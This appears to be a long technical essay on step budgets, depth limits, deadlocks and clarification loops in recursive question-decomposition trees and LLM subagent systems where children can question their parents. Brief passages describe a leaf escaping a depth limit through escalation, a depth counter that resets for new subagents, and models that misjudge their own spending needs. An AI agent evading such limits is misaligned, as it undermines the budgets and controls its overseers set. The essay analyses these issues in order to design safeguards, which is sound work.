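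A request for more steps uses as many steps as any other upward question. If a workspace on level 3 asks the root for five more steps, the request itself adds six steps to the tree. The child also has to ask before it runs out, because asking takes a step. Small initial shares therefore make sense when a few children need much more than the rest and nobody can tell in advance which ones. If nearly all of them will need more, the parent saves steps by giving them enough at the start.

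Some evidence suggests that a worker shouldn't decide whether to increase its own budget. Ramp gave GPT-5.4 an initial budget of 50,000 tokens for each of a series of coding tasks. It concluded from its evaluations that models able to code were poor judges of when their own work justified more spending. Ramp sells spending controls, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The conclusion fits an arrangement in which the parent decides, though a parent that runs on the same model as its child may not judge much better.

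Whoever decides, the extra steps must come out of an existing budget. If a parent could grant 20 steps without deducting them from its own balance, the whole tree could exceed its limit. *Token Budgets* (2026) enforces this with the Rust compiler, which rejects any attempt to copy a budget. Using part of a budget consumes the old one and produces a new one with the remainder, so a parent that hands over part of its budget can't accidentally keep using that part. Any code with access to the function that creates budgets can still make a new one from nothing.

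Ought's agents, by contrast, are easy to copy. Suppose the heat-pump child pauses with 100 steps left to ask its question, and the root sends two different replies to that paused version. There are now two versions of the child, and each might appear to have 100 steps. To let a tree interact with the outside world, Ought proposes a pointer that nobody can copy, and the same idea could prevent this duplication. A worker who passes the pointer on loses access to it, and sending it a message uses it up and returns a new one with the reply. A budget that worked the same way could belong to only one version of the child at a time.

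A system can also spend the same step twice if it stops waiting for a worker too soon. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which workers A and B may each make one payment. B makes its payment and A sends its own, but the response to A gets lost. After a while the controller declares A dead and refunds its unit to the parent. B then uses the refunded unit to make a second payment, and A's original payment also goes through, making three payments on a budget for two.

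A return channel would create many opportunities for this mistake, because a child that is waiting for a reply can look just like one that has crashed. If the root gave up on the heat-pump child and moved its 100 remaining steps to the child working on gas bills, a late reply could restart the first child, and the tree might use 100 steps more than it had. Zhu and Wang keep an uncertain operation's budget reserved until there is reliable evidence of how the operation ended, and they do not accept elapsed time as evidence. If no such evidence arrives, the system treats the budget as permanently spent. The equivalent for an upward question would be to take back a child's steps only after making sure it cannot resume.

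*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that make payments on a person's behalf, applies similar accounting to money. A subagent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and each payment it makes also reduces the parent's budget. The agents in a subtree therefore can't together spend more than the agent at the top is allowed to. Since the debits happen during the subcall, the system doesn't have to wait for a final report, as a parent does under Ought's rule. AESP also checks the budget and reserves the amount in a single operation, so two requests can't both reserve the same money. A root with one spare step would need the same protection if three questions arrived at once.

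In AESP, a parent cannot approve its subagent's requests. Each request goes to the human, together with the chain of agents above the requester, and any increase in a spending limit needs a biometric check such as a fingerprint. This is much like sending every question straight to the root, and it can overload the person there. In Wang's example, an attacker triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes, after which the human may start approving them without reading carefully. Even without an attack, the root of the idealised tree would have to handle 120 questions.

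### Reading the workspace again

Turns get longer as a workspace fills up, but a count of steps weights them all equally. A worker who takes over has to read what is already there before she can add anything. Language-model agents typically do the same. In Feng and colleagues' system, for example, the prompt at each step contains the subagent's whole history up to that point.

Suppose that the root's workspace starts with 1,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and that each question and its reply add another 200. The root handles q questions one after another, so it takes q + 2 turns. Leaving aside the children's answers and the question it is currently reading, the number of tokens it reads is

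1,000 × (q + 2) + 200 × q(q + 1)/2.

The first part is the original text, which the root reads on every turn. The second is the earlier exchanges, each of which it rereads on every later turn.

| Questions to the root | Steps at the root | Tokens it reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 6,200 |
| 30 | 32 | 125,000 |
| 120 | 122 | 1,574,000 |

With 120 questions instead of three, the root takes about 24 times as many steps but reads about 250 times as many tokens. Once the exchanges make up most of the workspace, the number of tokens read grows roughly with the square of the number of exchanges. The total of 1,013 steps therefore understates the burden of sending every question to the root.

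If the budget is in tokens, this rereading counts against it too. Ye and Tan subtract the tokens an agent has to read from its budget and treat only the rest as available for reasoning and output. The more questions a parent has to answer, the fewer tokens it would have left for thinking about the replies.

The parent also can't predict exactly how many tokens a reply will take, because the full count is available only after the model has finished. A monitor can block the next call but can't stop a long one halfway. In one of Ye and Tan's 50 trials with a chain of three research agents, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. A reserve in tokens therefore needs a safety margin, while a reserve of three steps is always enough for three replies.

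Ought wants a fixed limit on how much of a workspace a worker sees, which would also limit how many tokens the worker reads each turn. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, the root would read at most 366,000 tokens over its 122 turns instead of 1,574,000. But the workspace in this example would be full after ten exchanges, and a worker would then have to shorten or hide something each time a new question came in.

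## What do upward questions do to recursion depth and waiting time?

An upward question adds no level to a decomposition tree because it goes to a workspace that already exists, as when the heat-pump child asks the root which cost it needs. In Feng and colleagues' system, a subagent that makes a request pauses while the orchestrator takes control, then resumes. But the child can't continue until it has the reply, so any call waiting for the child may have to wait longer too.

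How long the household waits depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. In the idealised tree without upward questions, four workers on levels 0 to 3 split questions, a leaf answers, and four workers combine answers on the way back up. This chain has nine steps, out of 161 in the whole tree. With d levels below the root, the chain has 2d + 1 steps, so a depth limit also limits the waiting time.

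This works only if parents pose their subquestions together. A parent that posed its three subquestions one at a time, reading each answer before going on, would take four steps instead of two. The tree would still have four levels, but all 241 steps would form one chain. Even a shallow tree can be slow. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of earlier work on language models that call themselves, reports that deeper recursion raised DeepSeek v3.2's time on a test of finding one fact in a long text from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds and cut its accuracy from 100 to 70 per cent. At a depth of only two, models made seemingly endless subcalls. These results come from a single run of 20 samples per condition.

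A chain can be long without any levels of recursion. In what Ought calls iteration, each worker receives the problem, the previous worker's partial answer and the number of turns remaining. The Relay experiments that Ought (2018) describes worked much like this, with an average of about seven turns per problem. A depth limit would not have shortened these chains, and it doesn't limit how many questions a parent and child exchange.

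### Nine, 17, 29 and 91 steps

Suppose one child on each level of the longest chain asks a question before starting work, and no other subcall asks anything. If the parents can answer directly, the four questions add two steps each, and the chain grows from 9 steps to 17.

If only the root knows the answers, a question from level k adds 2k steps. The four questions then add 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 steps, making the chain 29 steps long. With d levels, the questions add d(d + 1) steps.

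The parent may also need more information before it can reply. If the heat-pump child asks whether to include new radiators, the root might first need to know whether the old ones would work with a heat pump. It could open a new subcall to find out, with as many levels below that subcall as the child has.

Let T(h) be the number of steps in the longest chain in a subtree with h levels below its top workspace. Five of these steps are single actions: the parent splits its question, the child asks a question, the parent opens a fresh subcall, the parent replies, and the parent combines the answers. The fresh subcall and the child's own work take T(h − 1) steps each, and the child's work can't start until the fresh subcall has finished, so T(h) = 5 + 2T(h − 1). With T(0) = 1, this gives 7, 19, 43 and 91 steps for one to four levels.

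| How the child gets its reply | Longest chain with d levels | With four levels | Time if every turn takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 2d + 1 | 9 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| The parent replies at once | 4d + 1 | 17 | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| The root replies, through every level between | d² + 3d + 1 | 29 | 7 hours 15 minutes |
| The parent replies after a fresh subcall | 6 × 2^d − 5 | 91 | 22 hours 45 minutes |

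These are calculations from the idealised tree, not measurements. When parents reply at once, the chain grows linearly because each extra level adds one question and the same number of steps. With escalation, growth is quadratic because the extra question also has to pass through more levels. With fresh subcalls, growth is exponential because each extra level puts everything below it into the chain twice. A fifth level would lengthen the three chains to 21, 41 and 187 steps.

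In Ought's 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller explains that each round of amplification adds a level, and that the slowdown may be tolerable for one round but adds up over several. The delay grows additively if parents already know the answers to their children's questions, but if they need new subcalls to find them, each round more than doubles the wait.

The figure of 91 assumes that workers inside the fresh subcalls ask questions too. If they asked none, the chain would have 37 steps and would grow quadratically. The figure also assumes that the worker at the top of each fresh subcall asks its own parent nothing before starting. If it asked one question and the parent replied at once, the chain would have 121 steps. If answering that question required another fresh subcall, whose top worker also had a question, and so on, the work might never finish.

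### Which questions keep everyone waiting

When subcalls run in parallel, a question lengthens the total wait only if it delays the child that finishes last. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an account of a coding session, reports that three of the subagents it ran in parallel took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes. The wait for those three was about 12 minutes, compared with 24.5 if they had run one after another. Waiting four minutes for a reply would not have changed that total if the fastest subagent had asked the question, but would have raised it to about 16 minutes if the slowest had.

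Children can also delay one another, because a parent takes one turn at a time. If its three children all ask at once, the last waits three turns for a reply. When every child in the idealised tree asks and every parent can answer, the longest chain can reach 25 steps rather than 17. If all 120 questions go to the root, the root takes 122 turns in sequence, more than four times the 29 steps calculated for one question per level.

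Even a single question can cause a long delay when subcalls run in batches. To train its K2.5 model to delegate, Kimi measured Critical Steps, which adds the orchestrator's steps in each stage to those of the slowest subagent in that stage, then sums over the stages. Suppose the gas-bill child needs 20 steps, while the heat-pump child asks its question after one step and needs 20 more after the reply. If the root replies at once, both finish after 22 steps. If the root reads messages only after the whole batch has stopped, the reply comes at step 21 and the heat-pump child finishes at step 41. Anthropic's lead agent, which waited for each batch of subagents to finish, would have had this problem.

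Keeping many workers busy doesn't guarantee a short wait. In the *SwarmBench* (2026) tests, Kimi K2.5 had more subagents running at once than any other model, but did not save proportionally more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6. *SwarmBench* measures the saving by dividing the time the work would take in sequence by the time it actually takes. For the idealised tree, this ratio is about 18 without questions, 10 with four questions on the longest chain, and 16 when all 120 children ask their parents. The household waits longest in the last case, but the ratio stays high because most of the extra steps happen in parallel.

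### Which level does a fresh subcall belong to?

A depth limit can restrict new subcalls only if the system has a rule for counting their level. Feng and colleagues' orchestrator can respond to a subagent's message by delegating to a new subagent. With only one level of subagents, the new subagent's level is clear. In a deeper tree, the root's subcall about the old radiators could count as level 1, because the root made it, or as level 2, because the heat-pump child's question made it necessary.

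Counting depth from the parent is simpler and produces the chain of 91 steps. Counting from the child that asked leaves the radiator subcall with two levels below it instead of three. A leaf's parent couldn't open a fresh subcall, because that subcall would fall on level 5, so the parent would have to reply from the information it already had. The longest chain would then have 37 steps, which matches the earlier 37 only by coincidence. This rule controls waiting time better, but it gives the least help to workers at the bottom, which have the least information about the plan.

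Counting depth from the parent also lets a leaf get around the limit. The leaf may not pose subquestions, but it can escalate a question to the root, which can open a subcall on level 1 and send the result back down. The leaf then gets the work of a 53-step subtree, even though no workspace lies below level 4.

The limit fails if the count restarts at zero for each new subcall, because every question would then let the parent start another four-level tree. With a question on every level, the chain would have to satisfy T(4) = 5 + T(3) + T(4), which no finite number does. Some software does restart the count. A code change labelled *feat*, in what appears to be a third-party copy of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, includes a test in which a "review" subagent has depth 0 and the next agent it creates has depth 1. The test does not show that anyone could use this to exceed the limit. It would be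 safer to pass the child's count up with its question, much as Vaniver suggested passing a count down the tree.

Sometimes the implementation adds depth that the tree of questions doesn't have. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes recursive language models that keep a stack of texts called frames, where the running model reads only the top one. A child's frame lies above its parent's. To answer a question from the child, the system could put a copy of the parent's frame on top of the child's, making the stack one frame taller until the reply was ready. A limit on the stack's height would then count the question as an extra level.

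Ought's alternative to asking the parent is a subcall that can inspect the ancestors' workspaces. It lengthens the chain by the same two steps as a question to the parent, but it also adds a level, because the worker who looks up the answer sits below the child. With a limit of four levels, a leaf could question its parent but could not use this alternative.

Lowering the depth limit would shorten the chain, but it could also reduce the range of problems recursion can solve. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the number of levels stays constant as problems grow, recursion can solve nothing that a single model couldn't solve by managing its context well, for instance by summarising. Deeper recursion can solve more. The proof applies to whole classes of problems, so it can't settle whether a boiler question needs three levels or four, but it is a reason to limit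 time separately from depth.

Several current tools set more than one kind of limit. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the Codex documentation, lists a default depth limit of one and a separate time limit for workers on certain batch jobs. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default depth limit of five levels and a separate setting for how long a subagent may run. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) limits the total time per question, allows the orchestrator 1,200 turns and each subagent 200, and by default stops waiting for subagents after 300 seconds.

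By contrast, OpenAI's API for multi-agent runs has no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents. It limits how many can be active at once, by default to three besides the root. With that limit, the idealised tree would take the time of at least 55 steps instead of nine, even without questions, because only three subagents at a time could work on the 159 steps below the root.

### Paused clocks

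Ought finds it cleanest to assume, for the abstract problem, that subcalls return instantly. If they took real time, the whole tree would have to finish within the top worker's 15 minutes. Each step would then get an average of 100 seconds in a chain of nine steps, and about ten seconds in a chain of 91.

If subcalls return immediately, the parent loses no time waiting, but she still has to write her replies. If each of the 100 copies in Ought's thought experiment asked her one question, she would have nine seconds per reply, even if she spent all of her 15 minutes replying.

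Rafael Harth, commenting under paulfchristiano's post, notes that HCH requires freezing time for a person whenever she consults a subtree. Real subcalls take time, so the nearest practical equivalent is to pause her timer, which gives her extra time to think. Upward questions add to that extra time. If the timer stays paused while she replies, every question gives her more untimed thinking about the plan. If it runs, she may have too little time left to combine the answers. The child also gets untimed thinking while it waits, and gets the most when its question goes all the way to the root.

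Replacing the workers, as Ought prefers, removes these advantages, though the household still waits for the whole chain. Ought's other option is for the worker to specify in advance a simple program to combine the answers. The longest chain in the idealised tree would then have only five human turns. But such a program could hardly tell the heat-pump child which cost to find, so the system would have to bring in a worker for each question.

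Some language-model systems let the parent keep working until it needs a result. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (2026) describes function calls that immediately return a placeholder so the model can carry on. This made an existing coding agent 1.4 times as fast on a set of software tasks. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an organiser that keeps thinking after it assigns a subquestion and pauses only when it requests an answer that isn't ready. Its workers send back results, not questions, but an organiser that was still working, unlike a paused one, could take a question on its next turn.

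### Ten levels without a conversation

Christiano guessed that ten levels, with ten queries and a day per person, might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity. He may have had strong HCH in mind, but neither he nor cousin_it set aside any time or queries for follow-up messages.

In a tree with ten levels, including the root, the longest chain takes 19 days without upward questions if each turn takes a day and parents pose their subquestions together. With one upward question from each level below the root, the chain takes 37 days if parents reply immediately, 109 if only the root can reply, and 3,067, or more than eight years, if every reply needs a fresh subcall.

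Questions would also leave less capacity for the physics. If everyone below the root spent one of her ten queries on a question to her parent, the tree would shrink from 1.1 billion people to about 484 million. If questions didn't count as queries, a parent who spent 15 minutes on each of her ten children's questions would still spend two and a half hours of her day answering them. One question each may well be too few, because a worker who has never learned calculus will probably need to ask what several of the words in a subquestion about curved space mean.

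## Does the computation still halt, and what stops clarification loops?

A one-way tree always finishes if its depth and the number of subquestions each worker can ask are both limited. With at most b subquestions per question and d levels below the root, there are at most 1 + b + b² + … + b^d workspaces, or 121 in the idealised tree. The leaves don't depend on any other workspace, so they all answer. The workspaces on level 3 then have the answers they need, then those on level 2, and so on up to the root, which finishes after 161 steps.

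That argument relies on each workspace waiting only for the workspaces below it. With a return channel, the heat-pump child can also wait for the root while the root waits for the child. The child might ask which cost the root needs, be unable to use the reply, and ask again. Each exchange adds two steps, and nothing limits the number of exchanges. The tree still has four levels and 121 workspaces, so the depth limit doesn't stop the loop.

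### Smaller questions and fixed points

Plain HCH has a related problem, because it has no depth limit. In the comments on paulfchristiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends, since a perfect imitation of a Hugh who asks the machine will ask it too. Vaniver replied that the recursion should terminate under his remedy, in which Hugh splits only the questions he can't answer, "so long as the answers can flow back up the pyramid".

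Kennaway then proposed a stricter rule. Hugh may ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense, and must do the rest himself. Nobody can keep choosing smaller questions forever in such an ordering, so every chain of subquestions ends. With positive whole numbers, for example, someone who starts at five can choose a smaller number at most four times in a row. Kennaway doubted that the rule gained much, because Hugh would get only the answer he would have reached unaided, and would get it sooner only if the machine could simulate him faster than he thinks. Ought's thought experiment assumes that the machine is that fast, and its worker has only 15 minutes.

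It is easy to tell which of two multiplications is smaller, but much harder to tell which of two questions about heating is. An upward question also seems to break the rule under any measure of size. "Which cost do you need?" is short, but it goes to the workspace that holds the boiler question, and the heat-pump question was only one part of that.

Vaniver's suggestion of passing down the whole stack of questions helps with circular dependencies. A worker who receives question A can see that A is already in the stack and refuse to start it again. But the stack lists only the subquestions that led to her workspace, so it doesn't change when the root and the heat-pump child exchange messages. To detect a clarification loop, the child would also need a record of those exchanges.

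When the recursion has no bottom, it may also be unclear what the right answer is. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that the definition makes HCH a fixed point, meaning a way of answering that Hugh would reproduce if he consulted a machine that answered that way. There can be many fixed points. Suppose Hugh passes on "What would the heat pump cost?" unchanged and repeats the machine's answer. Then £12,000 and £27,000 are both consistent with the definition. If he instead adds a pound to whatever the machine returns, no number is consistent.

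cousin_it worried about stranger fixed points too, such as a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into returning the same universal answer. Christiano agreed that if the queries aren't well-founded, HCH isn't uniquely defined even for a fully specified Hugh. If one of the possible solutions is bad, he thought, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

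Upward questions can produce the same ambiguity in a tree with only two levels. Suppose the heat-pump child uses whatever period the root confirms, and the root confirms whatever period the child proposes. Ten years and £22,000 would be consistent with both rules, and so would 15 years and £27,000. If each waits for the other to choose, they never reach either answer.

Rafael Harth's comment describes a version that avoids the circularity. The first predictor learns to predict the human's output, and each later one learns to predict the output of the previous stage. Each stage depends only on an earlier one, so it is well defined, although the full HCH would take infinitely many rounds of training. The stage number serves as Kennaway's "smaller", so nobody has to compare the content of two questions.

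### Four clarification loops

A clarification loop can arise between just two workspaces. A worker at the heat-pump child asks which cost is needed at the root, and a worker at the root replies, "The full cost." The child's next worker asks whether that means the full cost of buying the heat pump or of owning it. The root's next worker replies, "Whatever the household would really pay," and the question has to be asked again. Each message is reasonable on its own, but no worker has followed the whole exchange because a new one takes every turn. Ought describes the general danger that a failure may go unnoticed because nobody sees the big picture, even if every worker does her best with the context she sees and does nothing that looks like a mistake locally.

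The root may also delegate the child's question. A new child then receives "Which heat-pump cost does the comparison need?" but has no more information about the comparison than the first child, so it asks the root the same question. If each new worker at the root delegates the question again, every round adds two steps and another workspace on level 1, while the first child keeps waiting.

Alternatively, the root could give up on the first child and ask a new one the original subquestion. In *Orchestra-o1* (2026), an orchestrator delegates work in rounds and may retry a failed or incomplete subtask in the next round with a more specific instruction, more context or a more capable model. A more specific instruction or more context could make clear which cost the root needs, but a more capable model with the same instruction would still have to ask or guess.

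Two siblings can wait for each other through their parent. Suppose the heat-pump child asks how many years it should cover. A worker at the root decides that the period should match the gas figure, and delays its reply until the gas-bill child has answered. The gas-bill child then asks the same question, and another worker at the root decides to wait for the heat-pump figure, so neither child can continue.

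Finished work can also start again. Suppose the heat-pump child has calculated the cost over 15 years and the gas-bill child has used ten. The root detects the mismatch and sends each a request to match the other. The heat-pump child changes its answer to £22,000 over ten years, the gas-bill child switches to 15, and the periods still don't match. Ought's persistent workspaces allow this, because a change in one can reopen its parent or its children. The answers would be consistent if both children used ten years or both used 15, but that never happens if they keep swapping periods.

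The thesis *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a similar "resolution loop" among robots. Changing who waits for whom clears one deadlock but causes another, which eventually brings back the first.

### When everyone is waiting

The thesis also distinguishes livelock, in which agents stay active without making progress, from deadlock, in which none of them can act. The siblings are deadlocked, while the other three loops are livelocks because some agent can always act.

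One way to find deadlocks between computers that exchange messages is to draw a wait-for graph, with an arrow from each process to every process it is waiting for. *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) distinguishes two cases. If each process needs everything it is waiting for, a cycle of arrows is enough for a deadlock. If any one message would let a process continue, a deadlock requires a knot, a group of processes that can all reach one another by following the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the group.

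For the second case, Chandy and colleagues call a group deadlocked if it meets three conditions. Every process in the group is idle, every process that could wake one of them is also in the group, and no messages are on their way between them. Suppose the root's third child is working on government grants. While it works, the root and the other two children don't meet the second condition, because the third child's answer will wake the root. The worker who reads that answer might notice the two pending questions and choose 15 years. If she only files the answer and goes back to waiting for the other two children, all three conditions hold.

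A single upward question can cause a deadlock. *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (2025) gives the example of a server that indirectly calls itself through a proxy, so that each ends up waiting for the other's response. A parent that can do nothing until its child answers would get stuck in the same way as soon as the child asked it a question. In another of the paper's examples, parallel queries may or may not deadlock, depending on how they reach their target. The siblings' deadlock could also depend on timing. If a worker at the root reads both questions together, she may see that she has to choose a period herself, so the same tree could finish on one run and stall on the next.

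Finding such cycles is easy if workers wait only for their parents and children. In any cycle of waits, the workspaces just before and after the deepest one must both be its parent, since its children would be deeper. The deepest workspace and its parent are therefore waiting for each other, so the system can find every cycle in the idealised tree by checking its 120 parent-child pairs. As Chandy and colleagues note, detection is also easy when every process communicates only with one central agent, which is roughly the root's position among its children.

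Pointers can make this harder by letting workers in distant branches wait for each other directly. For processes that need everything they are waiting for, Chandy and colleagues detect deadlock with short messages called probes. The controllers that manage the processes pass a probe along the chain of waits, and none of them needs to know the state of the whole network. If the probe returns to the process where it began, that process is deadlocked.

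In *SyncPlan* (2026), a coordinator for several language-model agents writes plans that include steps at which one agent waits for another. To detect deadlocks, the system searches the wait-for graph for cycles at every frame and has the coordinator replan if it finds one. O'Connor's *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (2026) instead tries to keep agents available while they wait. Agents write their own control programs in its language, SPELL, and any incoming message can normally wake a waiting agent. A parent that worked like this could take its child's question while waiting for the child's answer, which would prevent the deadlock between a parent and a single child. It would not stop a worker at the root from reading both siblings' questions and putting off both replies.

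A computation can stall without a cycle. *DPBench* (2026) tested language-model agents that compete for shared resources and found that they tended to wait by default, rather than in a circle where each agent waits for the next. It did not test parent and child calls, but a worker that waits for no one in particular adds no arrow to the graph, so a search for cycles would miss it.

Livelocks are harder still to detect. Chandy and colleagues consider a process A that is waiting for a message from process B, which B will send only after it finishes a loop. Deciding whether A will wait forever would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do in general, so they don't count A as deadlocked. Ought points out that workers with recursion and pointers can carry out any computation that a computer can. No general test can therefore determine whether an arbitrary decomposition tree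 with unlimited steps will finish.

### Why a budget guarantees halting

A system doesn't have to recognise loops in order to end them. Let B be the number of steps that the tree receives at the start, and R the number that all its workspaces together have left. Suppose that the system follows three rules:

- Every turn uses at least one step from the workspace's budget, whatever the worker does with the turn, and a workspace with no steps left gets no more turns.
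- Nothing increases R. A parent that gives a child ten steps has ten fewer itself, and the same applies when a child returns steps.
- Budgets change hands only as part of a turn.

R starts at B, falls by at least one with every turn and can't go below zero, so there can be at most B turns. The proof doesn't depend on the depth of the tree, the number of workspaces or the content of the messages, so it covers all four loops. It also satisfies Kennaway's requirement in a different form, because the remaining budget gets smaller even if the questions don't.

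The halting guarantee depends on each rule. If the first message used one step, the second half a step, the third a quarter and so on, a parent and child could exchange messages forever in less than two steps. Ought's basic limit has a similar problem because it counts only calls to a human worker, not reuse of her saved responses. Two workspaces could therefore exchange saved messages indefinitely without a new call, so a saved response must also count as a step. Duplicating a budget or refunding it too early would break the second rule. Each turn must also end, which Ought ensures for people with a 15-minute limit.

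Feng and colleagues, whose subagents can pause to ask the orchestrator for changes, also rely on a budget. Their orchestrator returns the accumulated results when it reaches the limit. On research and digital-assistant tasks, the system has 300 steps in total and can create up to ten subagents, each with 30 steps by default. On software tasks, all attempts and revisions share a budget of 500 steps, and the orchestrator may not request more steps than remain.

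The guarantee is weak because a deadlocked tree satisfies it. Workers who only wait use no steps, so the household could wait forever without the guarantee being broken. The system also needs a time limit, or a rule that wakes a worker at the root when nobody else can act.

A livelock can use up the whole budget without producing an answer. Suppose the workspaces in the idealised tree share a budget of 401 steps. The root uses one to pose its subquestions, and then the root and the heat-pump child keep rephrasing their messages to each other. They can exchange 200 questions and 200 replies before the steps run out, which takes 100 hours at 15 minutes per turn. The work then halts, as proved, but the household has learned nothing new about heat pumps.

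Ought hopes for the much stronger guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality, the system can reach that quality with some finite amount of computation. A loop that uses every step it gets would defeat this guarantee, because a larger budget would only make the loop longer.

Budgets remove the ambiguity about fixed points if the workers always respond the same way to the same context and take turns in a fixed order, because the run can then end in only one way. But whether the answer covers 10 years or 15 may still depend on which child happened to ask first.

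### Limits on questions and escalation

A cap on questions stops a loop earlier. If each child may ask at most r questions and its parent replies directly, the 120 children in the idealised tree can add at most 240r steps. With the 161 steps of ordinary work, the tree takes at most 401 steps for r = 1, 641 for r = 2 and 881 for r = 3.

A child with more good questions than the cap allows has to guess the answers to the rest. The cap gives it a reason to combine questions, as in "Which cost do you need, and over how many years?" But it can only combine questions about uncertainties it has already identified, which may not include the radiators.

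A cap also fails if the parent can keep creating children, since each new child can ask r more questions. The loop in which the root delegates the child's question could then go on indefinitely. Parents therefore need a limit on the total number of subquestions they pose, including those they pose to reply. If the limit were four instead of three, the tree could have up to 340 children, and direct questions could add 680r steps. The loop that reopens finished work needs a separate limit, because the root starts each round and the loop can continue even if the children ask nothing. If the children's question counts restarted with each round, they could also ask more questions every time.

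A ceiling on escalation limits how far up a question can travel. The following figures assume that every child in the idealised tree asks one question and that each question travels up to the ceiling or the root, whichever is nearer.

| Highest ancestor a question can reach | Extra steps | Steps in the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 240 | 401 |
| Grandparent | 474 | 635 |
| Great-grandparent | 690 | 851 |
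| Root, from any level | 852 | 1,013 |

If questions can go no higher than the grandparent, a leaf's question stops at level 2. When the leaf is pricing radiator valves and only the root knows whether the plan includes new radiators, the question stops two levels below the root. The worker on level 2 has to guess, and the leaf may treat the guess as an informed instruction.

This ceiling doesn't stop a parent and child from rephrasing, because their messages never travel more than one level. It can stop a question from circulating through the tree, but only if the count is passed along with the question. Otherwise, the root could send the question to a new child and the count would restart at zero.

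### Recognising a repeated question

A system could also stop a loop by checking whether the same situation has come up before. If it stores every context, it can look up each new one with little computation. Suppose workers always respond the same way to the same context. If the state of the whole tree, apart from its budgets, then repeats exactly with the same worker due to act next, the tree will keep repeating itself until the budget runs out.

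In practice, exact repetition may never occur. If workspaces keep a full record, each exchange makes the record longer, so the next context differs from all earlier ones even if the new message is identical to an old one. The system would have to compare recent messages rather than whole workspaces. It would then catch a child that sends "Which cost do you need?" twice, but not one that follows it with "What kind of cost?" and "Cost in what sense?" Limiting message length doesn't help much either, because even with only the 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10^572 possible messages of 400 characters.

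Feng and colleagues describe a subagent that kept rewording web searches rather than questions to a parent. It needed the estimate of Greenland's 2020 population that appeared on Wikipedia on 1 January 2021. Most of its first 24 actions were search attempts with different date constraints, site restrictions and other terms, so a check for identical searches could easily have missed the repetition. At its 27th action, the subagent asked the orchestrator for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code, instructions for using it and a budget of 15 steps, and the subagent found the figure on its next action. Feng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their system, so it doesn't show how often asking ends such a search.

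Ought mentions that a system might learn to recognise when two questions probably mean the same thing. This would catch more loops, but it would also stop some useful questions. "What would it cost with old radiators?" and "What would it cost with new radiators?" differ by one word, and the heat-pump child may need both answers. Even an identical question can be worth repeating, because "Over how many years?" may have a new answer if the root has changed its plan since the first reply. The check could also compare the parent's notes, but then a trivial edit to the notes would let the loop continue.

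Showing workers the history and leaving them to spot the pattern may not be enough. In *DPBench*, memory of past time steps had no detectable effect unless the agents could also communicate over several rounds. That result concerns competition for resources, so it is only indirect evidence about a parent and child, who do communicate.

### The forced final turn

When a cap, ceiling or repetition check stops a child from asking a question, the system can give the child a final turn. In that turn, the child must either answer under a stated assumption, such as "£27,000, assuming you want the total over 15 years", or report that it has failed, as in Vaniver's "I didn't know how to make progress on the subproblem you gave me".

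Several recent systems have some form of final turn. *Orchestra-o1* and one of the *AOrchestra* prompts both require a subagent to finish when five or fewer steps remain. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), each part of a task has its own orchestrator. An orchestrator that reaches an execution limit collects whatever reports are available in the remaining time and returns the findings they support, together with any gaps. The result includes a resolved or unresolved outcome, so the recipient can tell a partial answer from a complete one. Feng and colleagues' system instead pauses a subagent that has used up its steps and informs the orchestrator, which can then revise the subagent's task or stop it.

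Final turns add no steps to the idealised tree, because each of its 121 workspaces already needs one step to give its answer. But each workspace has to reserve that step rather than use it to ask another question. A fixed threshold like the one in *Orchestra-o1* would work badly for this tree. When each child can ask one question, a leaf has only two steps, so the threshold would force it to finish before asking anything. A level-1 child has 132 steps and could lose five without much harm.

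A stated assumption helps only if the parent reads it. If the heat-pump answer goes straight into a calculation as "£27,000", the assumption behind it is lost. Siblings may also make incompatible assumptions, so that the root receives a heat-pump cost over 15 years and gas bills over ten. A failure report is safer, but it can restart a loop if the parent asks a new child the same subquestion. The new attempt should therefore count towards the parent's limit on subquestions and use the parent's remaining budget.

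To see how the safeguards work together, suppose the root and the heat-pump child start the rephrasing loop in a tree with a cap of two questions per child. The full budget is 641 steps. The root keeps eight to pose its subquestions, send up to six replies and combine the answers. It gives each child 211. When a child has used both questions, the system removes the command for asking from its workspace, and the child must then continue under an assumption or report failure. The table counts only turns at the root and in the heat-pump branch, and assumes that no subcall further down asks a question.

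| Turn | Workspace | What the worker does | Questions the child has left | Steps left at the root | Steps left in the heat-pump branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | Poses the three subquestions | 2 | 7 | 211 |
| 2 | Heat pump | Asks "Which cost do you need?" | 1 | 7 | 210 |
| 3 | Root | Replies "The full cost" | 1 | 6 | 210 |
| 4 | Heat pump | Asks "The full cost of buying it or of owning it?" | 0 | 6 | 209 |
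| 5 | Root | Replies "Whatever the household would really pay" | 0 | 5 | 209 |
| 6 | Heat pump | Notes that it will assume the total over 15 years, and splits its question | 0 | 5 | 208 |
| 58 | Heat pump | Answers "£27,000, assuming you want the total over 15 years" | 0 | 5 | 156 |

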